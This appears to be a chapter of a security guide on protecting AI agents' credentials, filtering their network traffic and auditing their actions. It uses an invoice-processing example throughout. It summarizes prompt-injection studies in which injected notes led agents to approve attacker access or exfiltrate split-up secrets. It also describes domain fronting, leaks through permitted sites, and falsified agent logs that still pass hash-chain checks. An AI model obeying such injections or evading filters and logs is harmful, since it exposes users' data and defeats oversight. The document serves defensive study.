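Keeping the API key from the agent is easier for calls to Claude. The operator can have the agent software send unencrypted requests to a local proxy, which adds the key and encrypts the requests before forwarding them.

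### A tool server that makes the authenticated call

A tool server avoids the encryption problem because the agent never writes the request. The agent calls an operation, such as "create draft", and a program outside the sandbox builds the authenticated request.

Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the user's OAuth token for MCP tools in a vault. When the model calls a tool, a dedicated proxy receives the call with a separate token that identifies the agent's session. The proxy uses that session token to look up the right credential in the vault, contacts the outside service and returns the result. Neither the sandbox nor the software that runs the model holds the user's token.

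The operator can also decide which operations to offer the agent. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) propose in *CapSeal* a local program that keeps the secrets and carries out only fixed-form web requests and specific actions on remote machines. They have built a prototype and planned how to test it. Someone has to provide a tool for each service, though, and the supplier's portal in the invoice example may not have a programming interface to build one on.

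A tool server also has to use the right person's credential. hi120ki found in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that anyone with API access to a company's workspace could use every credential stored there. If Alice stores her Notion token, Bob can start a session with her vault and read her documents through the agent. The server is then a confused deputy, although the token never leaves the vault. hi120ki recommends giving only administrators direct access to the service and letting employees register their own credentials through a separate page.

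Another arrangement stores the passwords with a second AI agent. The prompt for one such agent in *From Monoliths to Swarms* (2026) forbids it to disclose credentials in any form, even in encoded text or error messages. This protection is much weaker than a vault because it relies on a model to follow an instruction.

### A resource set up with access in advance

An operator can sometimes connect the agent to what it needs before the task begins. Managed Agents does this for projects stored with Git, a tool for tracking and sharing versions of code. A developer gives the service a GitHub token, which it uses to copy the project into the sandbox and link the copy to the original. The agent can then download and upload changes with the usual commands, without supplying a token.

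A common shortcut is to write the Git access token into the repository copy's settings file, where any program in the sandbox can read it. According to *Managed Agents*, a reference file for developers, Anthropic's service never puts the token in the sandbox. A proxy on Anthropic's side holds the token and adds it to each Git request after the request leaves the sandbox.

An agent that proposes changes for review on GitHub also needs GitHub's tool server, which uses a separate credential. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* advises developers to give tokens only the permissions they need.

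The invoice company could use the same idea without Git. A small program could sign in to the supplier's portal each morning and put new invoices in a folder that the agent can read. Only that program would hold the portal password, and the agent would have no access to the portal.

### A password manager that fills the login page

Most websites still expect someone to type a password into a page. 1Password, a company that makes a password manager, offers an integration called 1Password for Claude that does this for the agent:

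1. Request: Claude asks for a login for a particular website. The password is in 1Password's encrypted storage, and the request only helps 1Password find the matching entry.
2. Approval: The 1Password desktop app shows the user which login Claude wants. The user can approve it, choose another or refuse.
3. Transfer: The app sends the approved login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension. The extension keeps it in memory until the agent's session ends, for nine hours at most.
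4. Pause: Claude stops reading the page.
5. Filling: The extension checks that the page's address matches the one saved with the login, fills in the password and submits the form. The password is briefly in the page, where the website's own scripts can read it.
6. Return: If the login fails, the extension clears the fields. Claude learns only whether the login worked and then starts reading the page again.

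The address check is a strong defense against phishing because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment. Most of the fake pages in Ahmed and colleagues' test had the wrong address, so a password manager that checks addresses would not have entered passwords on them.

While Claude controls a browser tab, 1Password also removes its usual suggestions from the page so Claude can't click one to get a login the user hasn't approved. Claude can see the titles, usernames and website addresses of approved logins, but not the passwords.

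The design works only on Macs, doesn't support passkeys, and may fail on sites where people sign in through another company, such as Google. A person has to approve access in each new session, so the invoice agent couldn't start work overnight. The pause works only if Anthropic's software stops reading the page. 1Password accepts that malicious code running under the user's account could interfere with the whole process.

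### A test of one vault

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested whether their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, keeps a credential hidden while the agent's code uses it. The code receives the name of a connection to a service, and the platform adds the credential to requests for that service.

On September 27, 2026, they ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, one with a connection to GitHub and the other to FRED, a database of economic statistics. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

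| What the probes tested | Probes | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| The platform adds the credential only for the intended service | 5 | 5 |
| The program's environment contains no credential | 2 | 2 |
| The file system contains no credential | 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated services receive no credential | 2 | 2 |
| The agent's code can't observe the credential | 2 | 2 |
| The sandbox can't get credentials from the cloud provider | 2 | 2 |
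| An authorized request succeeds | 1 | 1 |

Several probes used echo services, websites that send back whatever they receive. If the platform had attached the GitHub credential to every outgoing request, the response would have included it. The successful GitHub request matters just as much, because a sandbox with no working network would have passed most of the other probes.

The FRED connection kept its key hidden but didn't work, because the vault put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the web address. The evidence that a credential can work while staying hidden therefore comes only from GitHub. Kenney and colleagues scored the FRED failure separately from the 16 security probes.

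The researchers acknowledge that sixteen hand-picked probes cannot give a failure rate. They didn't repeat the probes to measure variation, and they didn't test redirects, token renewal, browser tools or approved services that an attacker has taken over. They also searched only for credentials in known formats, so they could have missed an unusual one. The basic mechanism worked in this test, but an outside team trying to extract the credential would provide much better evidence.

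### Using a credential without reading it

Even if a credential is perfectly isolated, the agent can still use it, and that may be all an attacker who controls the agent needs. For example, Docker's sandboxes can connect to the helper program on the host that holds the user's SSH keys. To log in over SSH, the user's computer uses a private key to sign a challenge from the remote server. Docker explains that the key stays on the host, but the sandbox can request signatures through a socket, a channel for messages between programs.

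If the sandbox's network rules allow it, a hijacked agent can therefore connect to one of the company's servers, pass the server's challenge through the socket and return the signature. The server then accepts the login as the user's. The agent loses this access when the sandbox stops, whereas an attacker with a copied key would keep it. But a single login may be enough to delete data or add the attacker's own key to the server.

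In *Sandboxing coding agents*, Lee describes running a second helper program that holds a key only his AI agents use, and connecting the sandbox to that program. He registered the key on GitHub for signing changes but not for logging in, so an agent can use it to mark work as its own but not to open his other projects. Ganesan proposes a more general solution in which, before signing anything, a program checks each action against limits that a person has approved. He has not yet built a full version.

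Hiding a website login from the agent leaves a similar vulnerability. After the login, the browser holds a session cookie, which is also a bearer credential. As *MFAz* (2025) explains, an attacker who obtains the session identifier in the cookie can replay it and act inside the session. The website may not ask for a one-time code, because the login has already happened.

1Password hides the password from the agent, but the session cookie ends up in the browser that the agent controls. Websites can stop scripts on a page from reading a cookie, but an agent with a command line on the same machine may be able to copy it from the browser's profile. Running the browser on another machine and letting the agent only see the screen and send clicks would prevent this. People also publish cookies by accident. Chen and colleagues found a skill whose code contained a session cookie and sent it with every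 request.

A signed-in agent can do harm without copying the session cookie. 1Password states that its guarantees don't cover what the agent does after signing in.

In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 to do routine work in a browser signed in to a simulated service. In one scenario, the agents were asked only to summarize a page, but a two-sentence note on it claimed that the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review. The agents followed the note's link and approved an outside program's access to the user's account. In the other scenario, they registered an attacker's address to receive the account's billing events.

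Without a defense, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced the attack, none of 92 runs led to an unauthorized request. In the first scenario, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded when Claude Haiku 4.5 was told that only the user's task could authorize access. If the attack succeeded on a real service, the outside program would receive its own token, which could keep working after the agent's session ended. The attacker would gain access without seeing the user's password or cookie.

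Hossen then had the service compare each request with a list of what the user's task authorized. The service rejected the request as unauthorized in all 70 attack runs and allowed it in all 73 runs where the task called for it. This is strong evidence for checking requests at the service, although it comes from a small simulated website that never asked for a second confirmation. Newer models may also resist such notes better.

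### Narrow tokens and hidden tokens

Anthropic argues that narrow permissions are not enough to protect a token the agent can read. In an early version of Managed Agents, the code Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. An attacker with those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. Anthropic says narrowing the tokens "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token", and that such assumptions become less safe as models improve. The company therefore moved the tokens to where code in the sandbox can't access them.

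A GitHub token can permit more than its owner intends. *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access*, by Haulos, describes an agent that used a token limited to two projects to post in a third. This was possible because GitHub lets any signed-in user open an issue in any public project. An attacker could have used such a post to publish private data.

However, hiding that token would not have prevented the post, because the token was valid and the request went to GitHub, an approved destination. Anthropic's point about improving models also applies to hidden credentials, since a more capable model can find more ways to misuse a service through a proxy. An agent that can use a hidden credential with broad permissions can still do everything those permissions allow.

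Kenney and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own product, scoring eight threats by likelihood and impact on a scale with a maximum of 25. They estimate that the vault reduces the threat from pasted secrets from 25 to 4, but the threat from connections with too many permissions only from 20 to 15. They did not measure these reductions, but the small estimate for excessive permissions is notable because it comes from the product's vendor. hi120ki likewise notes that Anthropic's vault can't narrow an OAuth token's scopes, so whoever sets up the connection has to request fewer of them.

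Narrowing the invoice agent's access takes priority over hiding its credentials. If the company only hides the employee's full login, a forged invoice can still lead the agent to change a supplier's bank details. If the company instead gives the agent a readable token limited to the three permitted pairs of operation and record, someone who steals the token could create false drafts until it expires, but could not change bank details or approve a payment. Moving the token to a tool server would also prevent the theft.

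## Filtering outgoing network traffic

Even with its credentials hidden, the invoice agent can still read supplier records and invoices and send them to any site it can connect to. Egress filtering controls which outside destinations the agent's environment may connect to and what it may send there. This shrinks N in the earlier formula, the set of effects the agent can reach over the network. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, N covered most of the internet.

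NVIDIA lists egress filtering first among the controls it considers mandatory for coding agents. Blocking connections to an attacker's machine prevents the agent from sending data there and prevents the attacker from using such a connection to operate the sandbox remotely.

### The path of one request

Capsem's *Network Isolation* describes a sandbox whose virtual machine has no real network interface. Suppose the invoice agent runs in such a machine and wants to open a page on the supplier's portal:

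1. Name lookup: The browser has the portal's name but needs its numerical address. Software in the virtual machine passes the question through a private channel to the host, which looks up the address if the rules permit it.
2. Redirection: The browser tries to open an encrypted connection to the portal. A rule in the guest kernel diverts the connection to a small relay program, which passes it through the private channel to a proxy on the host.
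3. Decision: The proxy decrypts the request and compares it with the operator's rules, such as an allowlist of sites.
4. Forwarding or refusal: If the rules allow the request, the proxy sends it to the portal and returns the response. Otherwise, the request never leaves the host.
5. Log entry: The host records the request and the decision.

When the filter blocks a request, someone has to decide whether the rule was right. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* tells users to check the log for what the sandbox blocked and why, and to allow the site only if the project needs it.

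Name lookups need their own rules because they can leak data. A program can put a secret in the name it looks up, and the query may reach whoever runs that domain's name server, even if the program never opens a connection. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to trusted resolvers, the servers that answer these queries, but a trusted resolver that accepts every query would still pass the secret on. Docker prevents this by applying its network rules to lookups too. It also blocks ping messages and, by default, UDP, which programs can use to send data without first opening a connection.

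### Why a proxy setting is not enforcement

Like the other controls, the filter has to run outside the agent's environment, or the agent could switch it off. Part of Capsem's system runs inside the virtual machine, including the rule that diverts connections. But deleting that rule wouldn't help the agent, because the only way out would still lead to the host.

Many operators direct traffic to a filtering proxy with an environment variable set to the proxy's address, but programs can ignore this variable. According to Anthropic, most common command-line tools follow it, but the standard web-request function in Node.js, a popular system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default. A hijacked agent can also delete the variable with one command. In either case, traffic bypasses the proxy if the sandbox has an ordinary network connection.

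If the proxy is the only exit, a program that ignores its proxy setting can't connect. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user's tests couldn't reach an outside service, and another user explained that Node.js needed the proxy setting. This kind of failure is annoying for the user but safe. Docker avoids much of the problem by also sending traffic from programs with no proxy setting through the host.

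Written instructions are an even weaker control. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) compared a one-page file of rules for coding agents with a gate that blocked forbidden requests to a simulated service. When two of the file's rules clashed on a task, three agents followed the task and one followed the rule.

The filter also has to cover every channel. An email tool that runs on a server outside the sandbox can bypass the sandbox's proxy when it sends data. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends applying the same controls to web browsing, programming interfaces, messaging, email, typed commands and skills, but found that few agents had even basic network filtering.

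### Filtering by address, hostname or content

| Basis of the decision | What the filter can check | What it misses | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical address | The other computer's address and port | Which website the program wants, if several share an address | Updates when sites change addresses |
| Claimed hostname | The site name the program gives | A false name, and everything inside the encrypted connection | Few, since no certificates are needed and content stays private |
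| Decrypted content | The full web address, the operation, the account and the data | Data that is encoded, split up or ordinary-looking | Certificates, loss of privacy and broken software |

Address filters work best for blocking whole ranges of addresses. An older version of Docker's sandboxes allowed internet access but blocked private networks, so the agent couldn't connect to other machines in the office. It also blocked the cloud provider's metadata service, where programs can often get credentials. Address filters are poorly suited to allowing a single website, because large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses.

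Anthropic's sandbox tool filters traffic by hostname. Its proxy reads the hostname a program gives when it connects and doesn't inspect the encrypted data. A malicious program can exploit this through domain fronting, in which it gives the name of a permitted site but requests a different one inside the encrypted connection. This works only if the same hosting company serves both sites and doesn't check that the names match.

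A decrypting proxy can detect the mismatch. In a demonstration by Collabnix, a program in a Docker sandbox tried to reach a text-sharing site. The proxy presented its own certificate in place of the site's, read the request, and refused it without connecting to the site.

As with a proxy that adds credentials, the drawbacks are that the proxy can read everything and that every program has to trust its certificate. To set up that trust, devsandbox, a sandboxing tool, sets separate variables for Node.js, Python, Git and other software. Programs that accept only one specific certificate, a practice called pinning, don't work with the proxy. In *Docker MCP Toolkit inside Docker Sandbox*, a forum user describes a tool for searching Amazon's documentation that failed because it didn't trust the proxy, although the agent's web search still worked.

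A strict filter has to refuse traffic it can't inspect. For example, Codex's read-only network mode disables SOCKS5, a general-purpose tunnel, because the proxy can't verify that the traffic inside only reads data (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Network Proxy*).

Installing a certificate is a small job for an invoice agent with one browser and two websites, and the extra control is probably worth it. For a coding agent that uses dozens of programs, hostname filtering with a very short allowlist may be more practical.

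### A test of destination filters

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different defenses stop leaks. The researchers asked an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to summarize a web page, and placed secret data in the text the model received. The page's title, description, body or links contained an instruction to send the secret to an attacker's server.

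The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 attack runs (88%) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary shown to the user looked harmless, so checking the agent's answers would have missed nearly all of them.

The researchers then tested defenses against one of the most successful attacks, with 30 runs for each.

| Defense | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
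|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Tags that mark web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both the instruction and the tags | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| Allowlist of sites | 100% | 0% |
| Filter for suspicious web addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking values | 0% | 0% |

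The allowlist result is the most convincing because the agent obeyed the attacker every time and the data still didn't get out. A newer model would try to send the data less often, but the allowlist would block those attempts too, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgment.

The other filters' perfect scores are weaker evidence. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks any address with the word "collect" in its path, and the researchers' own attack used such addresses. With the two content filters, the agent's attempt rate fell from 100% to 23.3% and 0%, which is odd because a filter that acts only after the agent makes a request shouldn't change how often the agent tries. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model changes its behavior when monitored, but a quirk in how the test counted attempts seems at least as likely.

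They also had the agent split a secret into four pieces and send each piece in a separate request. The first request then revealed sensitive data in 26.3% of runs, down from 96.7%. A four-character fragment looks like ordinary technical data, so a filter that checks requests one at a time can easily miss it. Splitting also made the attack less reliable. Across all configurations, the attack reached the attacker's server in an average of 77% of runs, compared with 99% when the agent sent the secret whole. The exact leak rates call for some caution because the reported rate for the first three requests is lower than the rate for the first alone, which should be impossible under the researchers' definition.

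More importantly, the allowlist test used an attacker's site that was not on the list. Lan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could use a permitted site instead, for example by taking it over or exploiting a page that forwards visitors elsewhere.

### Leaks through permitted sites

Suppose the invoice agent still uses the employee's full login, and the company's allowlist contains only the supplier's portal and the accounting system. A poisoned invoice contains an instruction to send the list of all 40 suppliers to an unknown "verification" site. The agent collects the list and tries to open the site. The host finds no matching entry on the allowlist, so it blocks the lookup and records the attempt, and the list stays inside the virtual machine.

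The next poisoned invoice contains an instruction to paste the list of supplier records into a comment on the supplier's portal. A destination filter doesn't stop this, because the portal is on the allowlist and the agent connects to it every day. The lookup succeeds and the proxy forwards the comment. An attacker who could place an invoice on the portal can probably read comments there too. With the narrow grant for one supplier, the agent could have leaked only that supplier's record.

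Many popular allowlist entries give a hijacked agent a way to leak data. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) points out that anyone can open a free account on the main sites for sharing code and software packages, so a hijacked agent can publish stolen data there. Wildcard entries, which permit every address under a domain, are even riskier. An entry meant for a company's own storage at a cloud provider may also cover storage that an attacker rents from the same provider.

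Preset lists make it easy to permit too much. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, cloud tasks in Codex have no internet access by default after setup. Users who turn it on can choose a preset list of about 70 domains for common programming needs, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. The security firm PromptArmor reported in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* in May 2026 that leaks researchers had demonstrated through this list still worked. Such demonstrations prove that data can leak through permitted sites, but they don't give a success rate to compare with the one in Lan and colleagues' test.

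Internal services need the same scrutiny. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that an internal service its sandboxes were permitted to use had become a path to the internet. Every permitted service is therefore part of the boundary, and its operator has to patch it and limit the service's outgoing connections. For example, the invoice company's accounting system may be able to email reports to any address. If the agent can use that function, it can send data to anyone by email, even though the accounting system is one of only two sites on its allowlist.

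### What to limit besides destinations

The company can first limit what the agent may do on each permitted site. Web requests have a method, such as GET for fetching a page or POST for submitting data. OpenAI lets Codex users restrict cloud tasks to GET and two other read-only methods. A similar rule on the supplier's portal would block the comment. The company would need an exception for signing in, which normally uses POST, and would also have to allow POST requests to the accounting system so the agent can create drafts.

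Read-only methods can still leak data because a web address can contain it. If an agent adds a customer's name to the address of a page it fetches from an attacker's site, the attacker can read the name in the server's log. PromptArmor notes that some online forms on well-known sites also accept data from a link. Blocking POST is therefore a good way to prevent unwanted changes, but it only partly protects against leaks.

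Rules for particular operations are more precise. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built *ceLLMate*, a browser extension that checks each web request an agent causes. They found that rules about clicks are easy to get around. When they stopped an agent from navigating directly to a site, it searched for the site and clicked on the result. Checking web requests works better because a request usually identifies the operation, such as adding a login key to a GitLab account, whichever button the agent used.

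In one system, a website's developers publish a list of its requests and what each one does. Rules based on this list can limit an agent to commenting on issues, or to placing orders below a certain price. The rules blocked the prompt injection attacks in the WASP benchmark and added 7.25% to 15% to the time taken. AI models chose suitable rules for a user's request with more than 94% accuracy, so some tasks still get the wrong rules.

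The extension would stop the invoice agent from commenting if its rules allowed only downloads. But it doesn't track where data comes from, so an agent that is allowed to comment can put the supplier list in a comment. It also assumes that the agent can't change browser settings, read local files or use the browser's developer tools, so it doesn't cover an agent with an unrestricted command line on the same machine.

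Even if the agent can reach only permitted services, an attacker can include their own key in a malicious instruction and have the agent upload data to the attacker's account on one of those services. A proxy that adds the company's credential can prevent this if it also refuses requests that contain any other credential. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a related check for code projects. Before the proxy attaches the real token, it verifies that the agent is uploading only to the branch, or line of development, that the operator chose.

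Limits on data volume are useful when a task normally sends very little. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which covers highly protected networks, includes comparing the volume and type of outgoing traffic with what operators expect. The invoice agent sends the portal little more than a login and requests for pages, so a sudden upload would stand out. But a volume limit could miss a list of 40 suppliers, which at 100 characters each is only 4,000 characters, or a password, which is far shorter. Lan and colleagues recommend limiting the number of requests per session and looking for patterns across several requests, which could catch a secret that the agent sends in pieces.

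A decrypting proxy can also search for sensitive content, such as the suppliers' bank account numbers. This catches a plain copy of the list but may miss an encoded one. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) argues that such inspection isn't designed for a hijacked agent that sends data through a legitimate encrypted service. In that case, it is more useful to ask whether the agent should have performed the action at all.

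OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* gives administrators a way to rank actions on permitted services by who can see the result. Reading from a trusted service is less risky than writing to it. Writing is riskiest when administrators can't be sure that the result is hidden from an attacker. By this standard, a comment on the supplier's portal is high risk, while a draft that only the company's accounting staff can see is medium risk.

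### Agents that need the open web

A short allowlist doesn't suit an agent that has to research unfamiliar websites. One compromise is to let the agent open many sites but act on only a few. The allowlist for computer-use agents in Microsoft's Copilot Studio works this way, according to the documentation for the preview version, although an administrator might expect it to block unlisted sites completely. If the list contains only microsoft.com and the Edge browser, for example, the agent can still open Bing from Edge's search bar, but its attempts to use Bing fail.

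This prevents the agent from filling in forms on unlisted sites, but the agent can still leak data by opening a web address that contains it. Microsoft advises companies to restrict web access separately, for example with a browser policy enforced through Intune, its device-management service. The agent product was due for general release in May 2026, and Digital Applied (2026) still described the same gap that month. Administrators should also check the default settings. Copilot Studio permits all websites unless someone adds a list, and ServiceNow's *Configure allowed websites for adaptive desktop actions* describes the same default for its web agent.

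*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a stricter version of this idea. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep one set of sites that the agent may read and another where it may also click and type. A separate check that never receives web content decides which sites are relevant. Chrome opens a web address generated by the agent's model only if the address is already publicly known. The first release tracked only the sites where the agent may click and type.

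OpenAI uses a similar check on addresses, described in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). It keeps an index of public web addresses, which it collects without access to users' conversations. An agent can automatically open an address in the index, since an address that was already public is unlikely to contain the user's data. For any other address, the agent has to look elsewhere or the user sees a warning. OpenAI considers a list of trusted sites too weak because many such sites redirect visitors to other sites, and a strict list causes so many warnings that people stop reading them.

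This rule covers most of the useful web without trusting whole sites. But Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* concludes that the rule makes attacks more complex without solving the problem. In July, Willison (2026) reported that a researcher had found a gap in a similar rule for Claude's web-fetching tool. Anthropic has since closed that gap.

For users with especially sensitive data, OpenAI offers a stricter setting called Lockdown Mode. It limits ChatGPT to stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. It also turns off agent mode, so users lose the computer-use agent. The protection is strong, but a malicious instruction in a stored page can still distort an answer.

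A company can separate open browsing from logged-in work. Suppose the invoice company also wants to look up suppliers' tax numbers online. One agent could browse in a sandbox with no logins or company files. It would receive only a supplier's name and return only a nine-digit number. A second agent would be signed in to the portal and the accounting system, with no access to other sites. A malicious web page could make the first agent return a wrong number, but that agent has no supplier list to leak and can't pass a written instruction to the second.

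The separation works because the company can define exactly what passes between the two agents. It is harder to use for a research report that combines confidential records with web sources. Microsoft lets administrators decide whether its Researcher agent may also use the company's work data when it browses the web.

Companies can also keep a separate browser session for each site, so a page on a supplier's portal, for example, opens in a browser that isn't signed in to the company's accounting system. This protects the accounting login from the portal, but an agent that controls both sessions can still read text in one and type it into the other. To prevent that, the company has to use separate agents or clear the agent's memory between sites.

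Blocking uploads is simpler. ServiceNow's web agent can download files but can't open them afterward, and it can upload files from the computer only through predefined actions. The invoice agent couldn't attach the supplier list as a file under such a rule, but it could still type the list into the portal's comment box.

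## Audit logs, revocation and undoing changes

The invoice agent can stay within its permissions and network rules and still enter a wrong amount. The company then needs to find out what the agent did, stop it and repair the damage. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how agents get and use authority. It argues that people should be able to trace every important action to a person, confirm that the action stayed within the authority that person delegated, and contest it. The review found few documented deployments that reliably allow all three.

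### What one action should leave behind

An audit log is a record of who did what, with which authority and result, kept where the agent cannot alter it. When the invoice agent creates a draft, the log entry could look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | December 3, 2026, 09:14:03 UTC |
| User | Ortiz, the employee who delegated the task |
| Agent | Invoice agent |
| Task | Task 8841, enter new invoices from supplier 12 |
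| Model version | The exact name and version of the model |
| Permission relied on | Grant 5120, which covers viewing supplier 12 and creating and editing its drafts |
| Credential reference | Token number 77c1 |
| Requested action | Create a draft for invoice 3307, for 480 dollars |
| Decision | Allowed |
| Destination | Accounting system |
| Result | Draft 9042 created |

The credential reference identifies the token without containing it, because anyone who read the token in the log could use it. *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, likewise advises services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token.

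The log has to record the details of each requested action. An entry that says only "Created a draft" doesn't let anyone check the amount or the supplier. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that the September version of the IETF draft requires logs to include the requested action but doesn't require details such as an email's recipient.

### Matching records from different places

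Four programs can each record part of the same event:

| Program | Its record of the draft |
|---|---|
| Agent software | The model read invoice 3307 and requested a 480-dollar draft for supplier 12 |
| Network filter | The sandbox sent a request to the accounting system, and the filter allowed it |
| Credential proxy | The proxy added token 77c1 to the request |
| Accounting system | The agent, acting for Ortiz, created draft 9042 for supplier 12, for 480 dollars |

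Only the agent software records what the model read, and only the accounting system records what changed. The company can match all four records if they carry the same request number. However, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) observes that existing auditing mechanisms often capture isolated events.

Suppose someone changes supplier 12's bank details at 11:20, and the company wants to know whether Ortiz or the agent did it. With a delegated token, the company can check the accounting system's record, which names the agent only if the agent acted. With a shared login, the company has to check whether the proxy and the filter recorded a request from the agent's sandbox at 11:20. If neither did, and the sandbox has no other way out, the change came from outside the sandbox, for example from Ortiz's desktop or from a thief with her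 password.

Matching log records can also reveal a stolen token. If a thief uses a copy of the token on another computer, the accounting system records an action by the agent, but the credential proxy has no matching record.

Zhao gives a hypothetical example in which a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. Company policy requires a signed-in person to approve each recipient and attachment beforehand, and an authorization server records the approval. An auditor compares that server's log with the logs from the agent and the mail gateway.

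| Evidence about one email | Finding |
|---|---|
| All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the server recorded an approval | The email followed the policy |
| The agent logged a confirmation in its chat window and the gateway delivered the email, but the server's complete log has no approval | The email broke the policy |
| The agent's log names no approval, and the company lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable |
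| The gateway delivered an email from the agent's account that the agent's log doesn't contain | Undecidable, because a person may have used the account |

One clear violation disproves the company's claim, but confirming the claim requires evidence about every email. Zhao proves that no reliable test can confirm such a claim if the agent and the team running it write all the records. Any set of records that fits the claim could also exist if the agent had sent an unapproved email and left it out. The records would be identical in both cases, so no test could tell them apart.

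### Why the agent's own account is not enough

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 frameworks for building agents. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the agent software.

Such records can mislead even when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model requests several at once, the software rejects the reply and prompts the model again, but doesn't save the reply or the rejection. In one set of tests, the records of 19 of 28 runs were missing calls for this or a similar reason. Among 365 unaltered records from five agents, the researchers found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent.

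They also made one careful change to each of 115 records and asked readers to identify the altered ones. Two AI models caught 49% of them. A third model caught 85%, but also flagged 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority vote, caught 37%.

Comparing the agent's record with a second one worked much better. The researchers' sandbox kept its own log of the processes that ran and the messages between the agent software and the model. A program then checked each record for events missing from the other. In a test with rules fixed in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 unaltered records. This is strong evidence for keeping a second record outside the agent software. But the second log covers only the agent's side of events, so the company still needs the accounting system's record to know whether a draft exists.

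### Append-only logs and hash chains

An append-only log lets programs add entries but not change or remove existing ones. In Managed Agents, Anthropic keeps such a log for each session, outside both the sandbox and the agent software. The software adds each event with the emitEvent function and reads earlier ones with getEvents. If the software crashes, a new copy can read the log and continue from the last event. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) describes the log as containing every model call, tool call and result.

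Code that takes over the sandbox therefore can't edit the session's history there. But the agent software still writes the entries, so the log can have the same gaps that Dai and colleagues found in other products. Customers can also delete a session and its history, so a company that needs the record should keep a copy elsewhere.

A hash chain makes changes to a log visible. A hash function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and changing the data changes the fingerprint. Each entry eᵢ gets a hash that also depends on the previous entry's hash:

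hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

If someone edits entry 2 of a five-entry log, its stored hash no longer matches. Correcting that hash breaks the match at entry 3, and the same happens at each later entry. But someone with full control of the log can recompute all the later hashes. To guard against this, an operator can use a secret key to calculate the hashes, or regularly store the latest hash with another party as a checkpoint.

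| Change to the log | Chain alone | Chain with an outside checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Editing, removing or reordering earlier entries | Detected, unless someone recomputes the later hashes | Detected if the checkpoint covers them |
| Removing the newest entries | Missed | Detected if the checkpoint covers them |
| Never recording an event | Missed | Missed |
| Recording something false from the start | Missed | Missed |

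*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) reports tests of a log chain with a secret key. The chain detected all 500 attempts to edit, delete, reorder or forge entries, though each log had only ten entries and the simulated attacker didn't have the key. Zhou (2026), in *CATP*, tested removing recent entries from a 600-entry log with a checkpoint at entry 400. The checkpoint revealed the removal when the log was cut to 350 entries, but not when it was cut to 550.

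Neither technique helps if the log was wrong from the start. Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's record and made the agent software falsify it. In 14 runs the software left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it invented a sentence. The chain passed verification in all 28 runs. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a more elaborate logging system, explicitly excludes guaranteeing complete records from its goals.

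*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when an organization keeps an append-only log in its own systems, outsiders still have to trust that organization. This is probably acceptable for the invoice company's own investigations, but less so in a dispute with the supplier.

### Signed decisions and receipts

Some systems also sign their records, which proves who issued a record but not that its content is true. Zhou's CATP works with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. It checks an action against the company's policy, writes the decision to a hash-chained log and only then allows the agent to continue. It can later issue a signed record of that decision for an auditor. The check and the log entry add about 85 milliseconds per action.

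To test the auditor's side, Zhou signed 13 records with a valid key. Some contradicted the log, for example by listing a different decision or tool. CATP's checking program accepted five contradictory records because it never compared those fields with the log entry. After Zhou added the comparisons, it gave the right answer for all 13 records.

For Codex, CATP joined the parts of a command into one line of text before computing its hash. A command to print "a b" as one item and a command to print "a" and "b" as two items produce different output, but they became the same line and got the same hash. More comparisons couldn't fix this. Zhou used artificial inputs and didn't show that an attacker could exploit the problem, but it means a valid signature may not identify which command the agent requested.

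Even a correct record shows only what CATP decided before the action. The command might fail afterwards, or the computer might run something else, so evidence of the result has to come from the system that made the change. In Zhu and Wang's prepare-and-commit protocol, an action counts as completed only if the receiving system returns a matching receipt. If no receipt arrives, the result is "indeterminate" rather than "failed", because the system may have made the change before the connection dropped.

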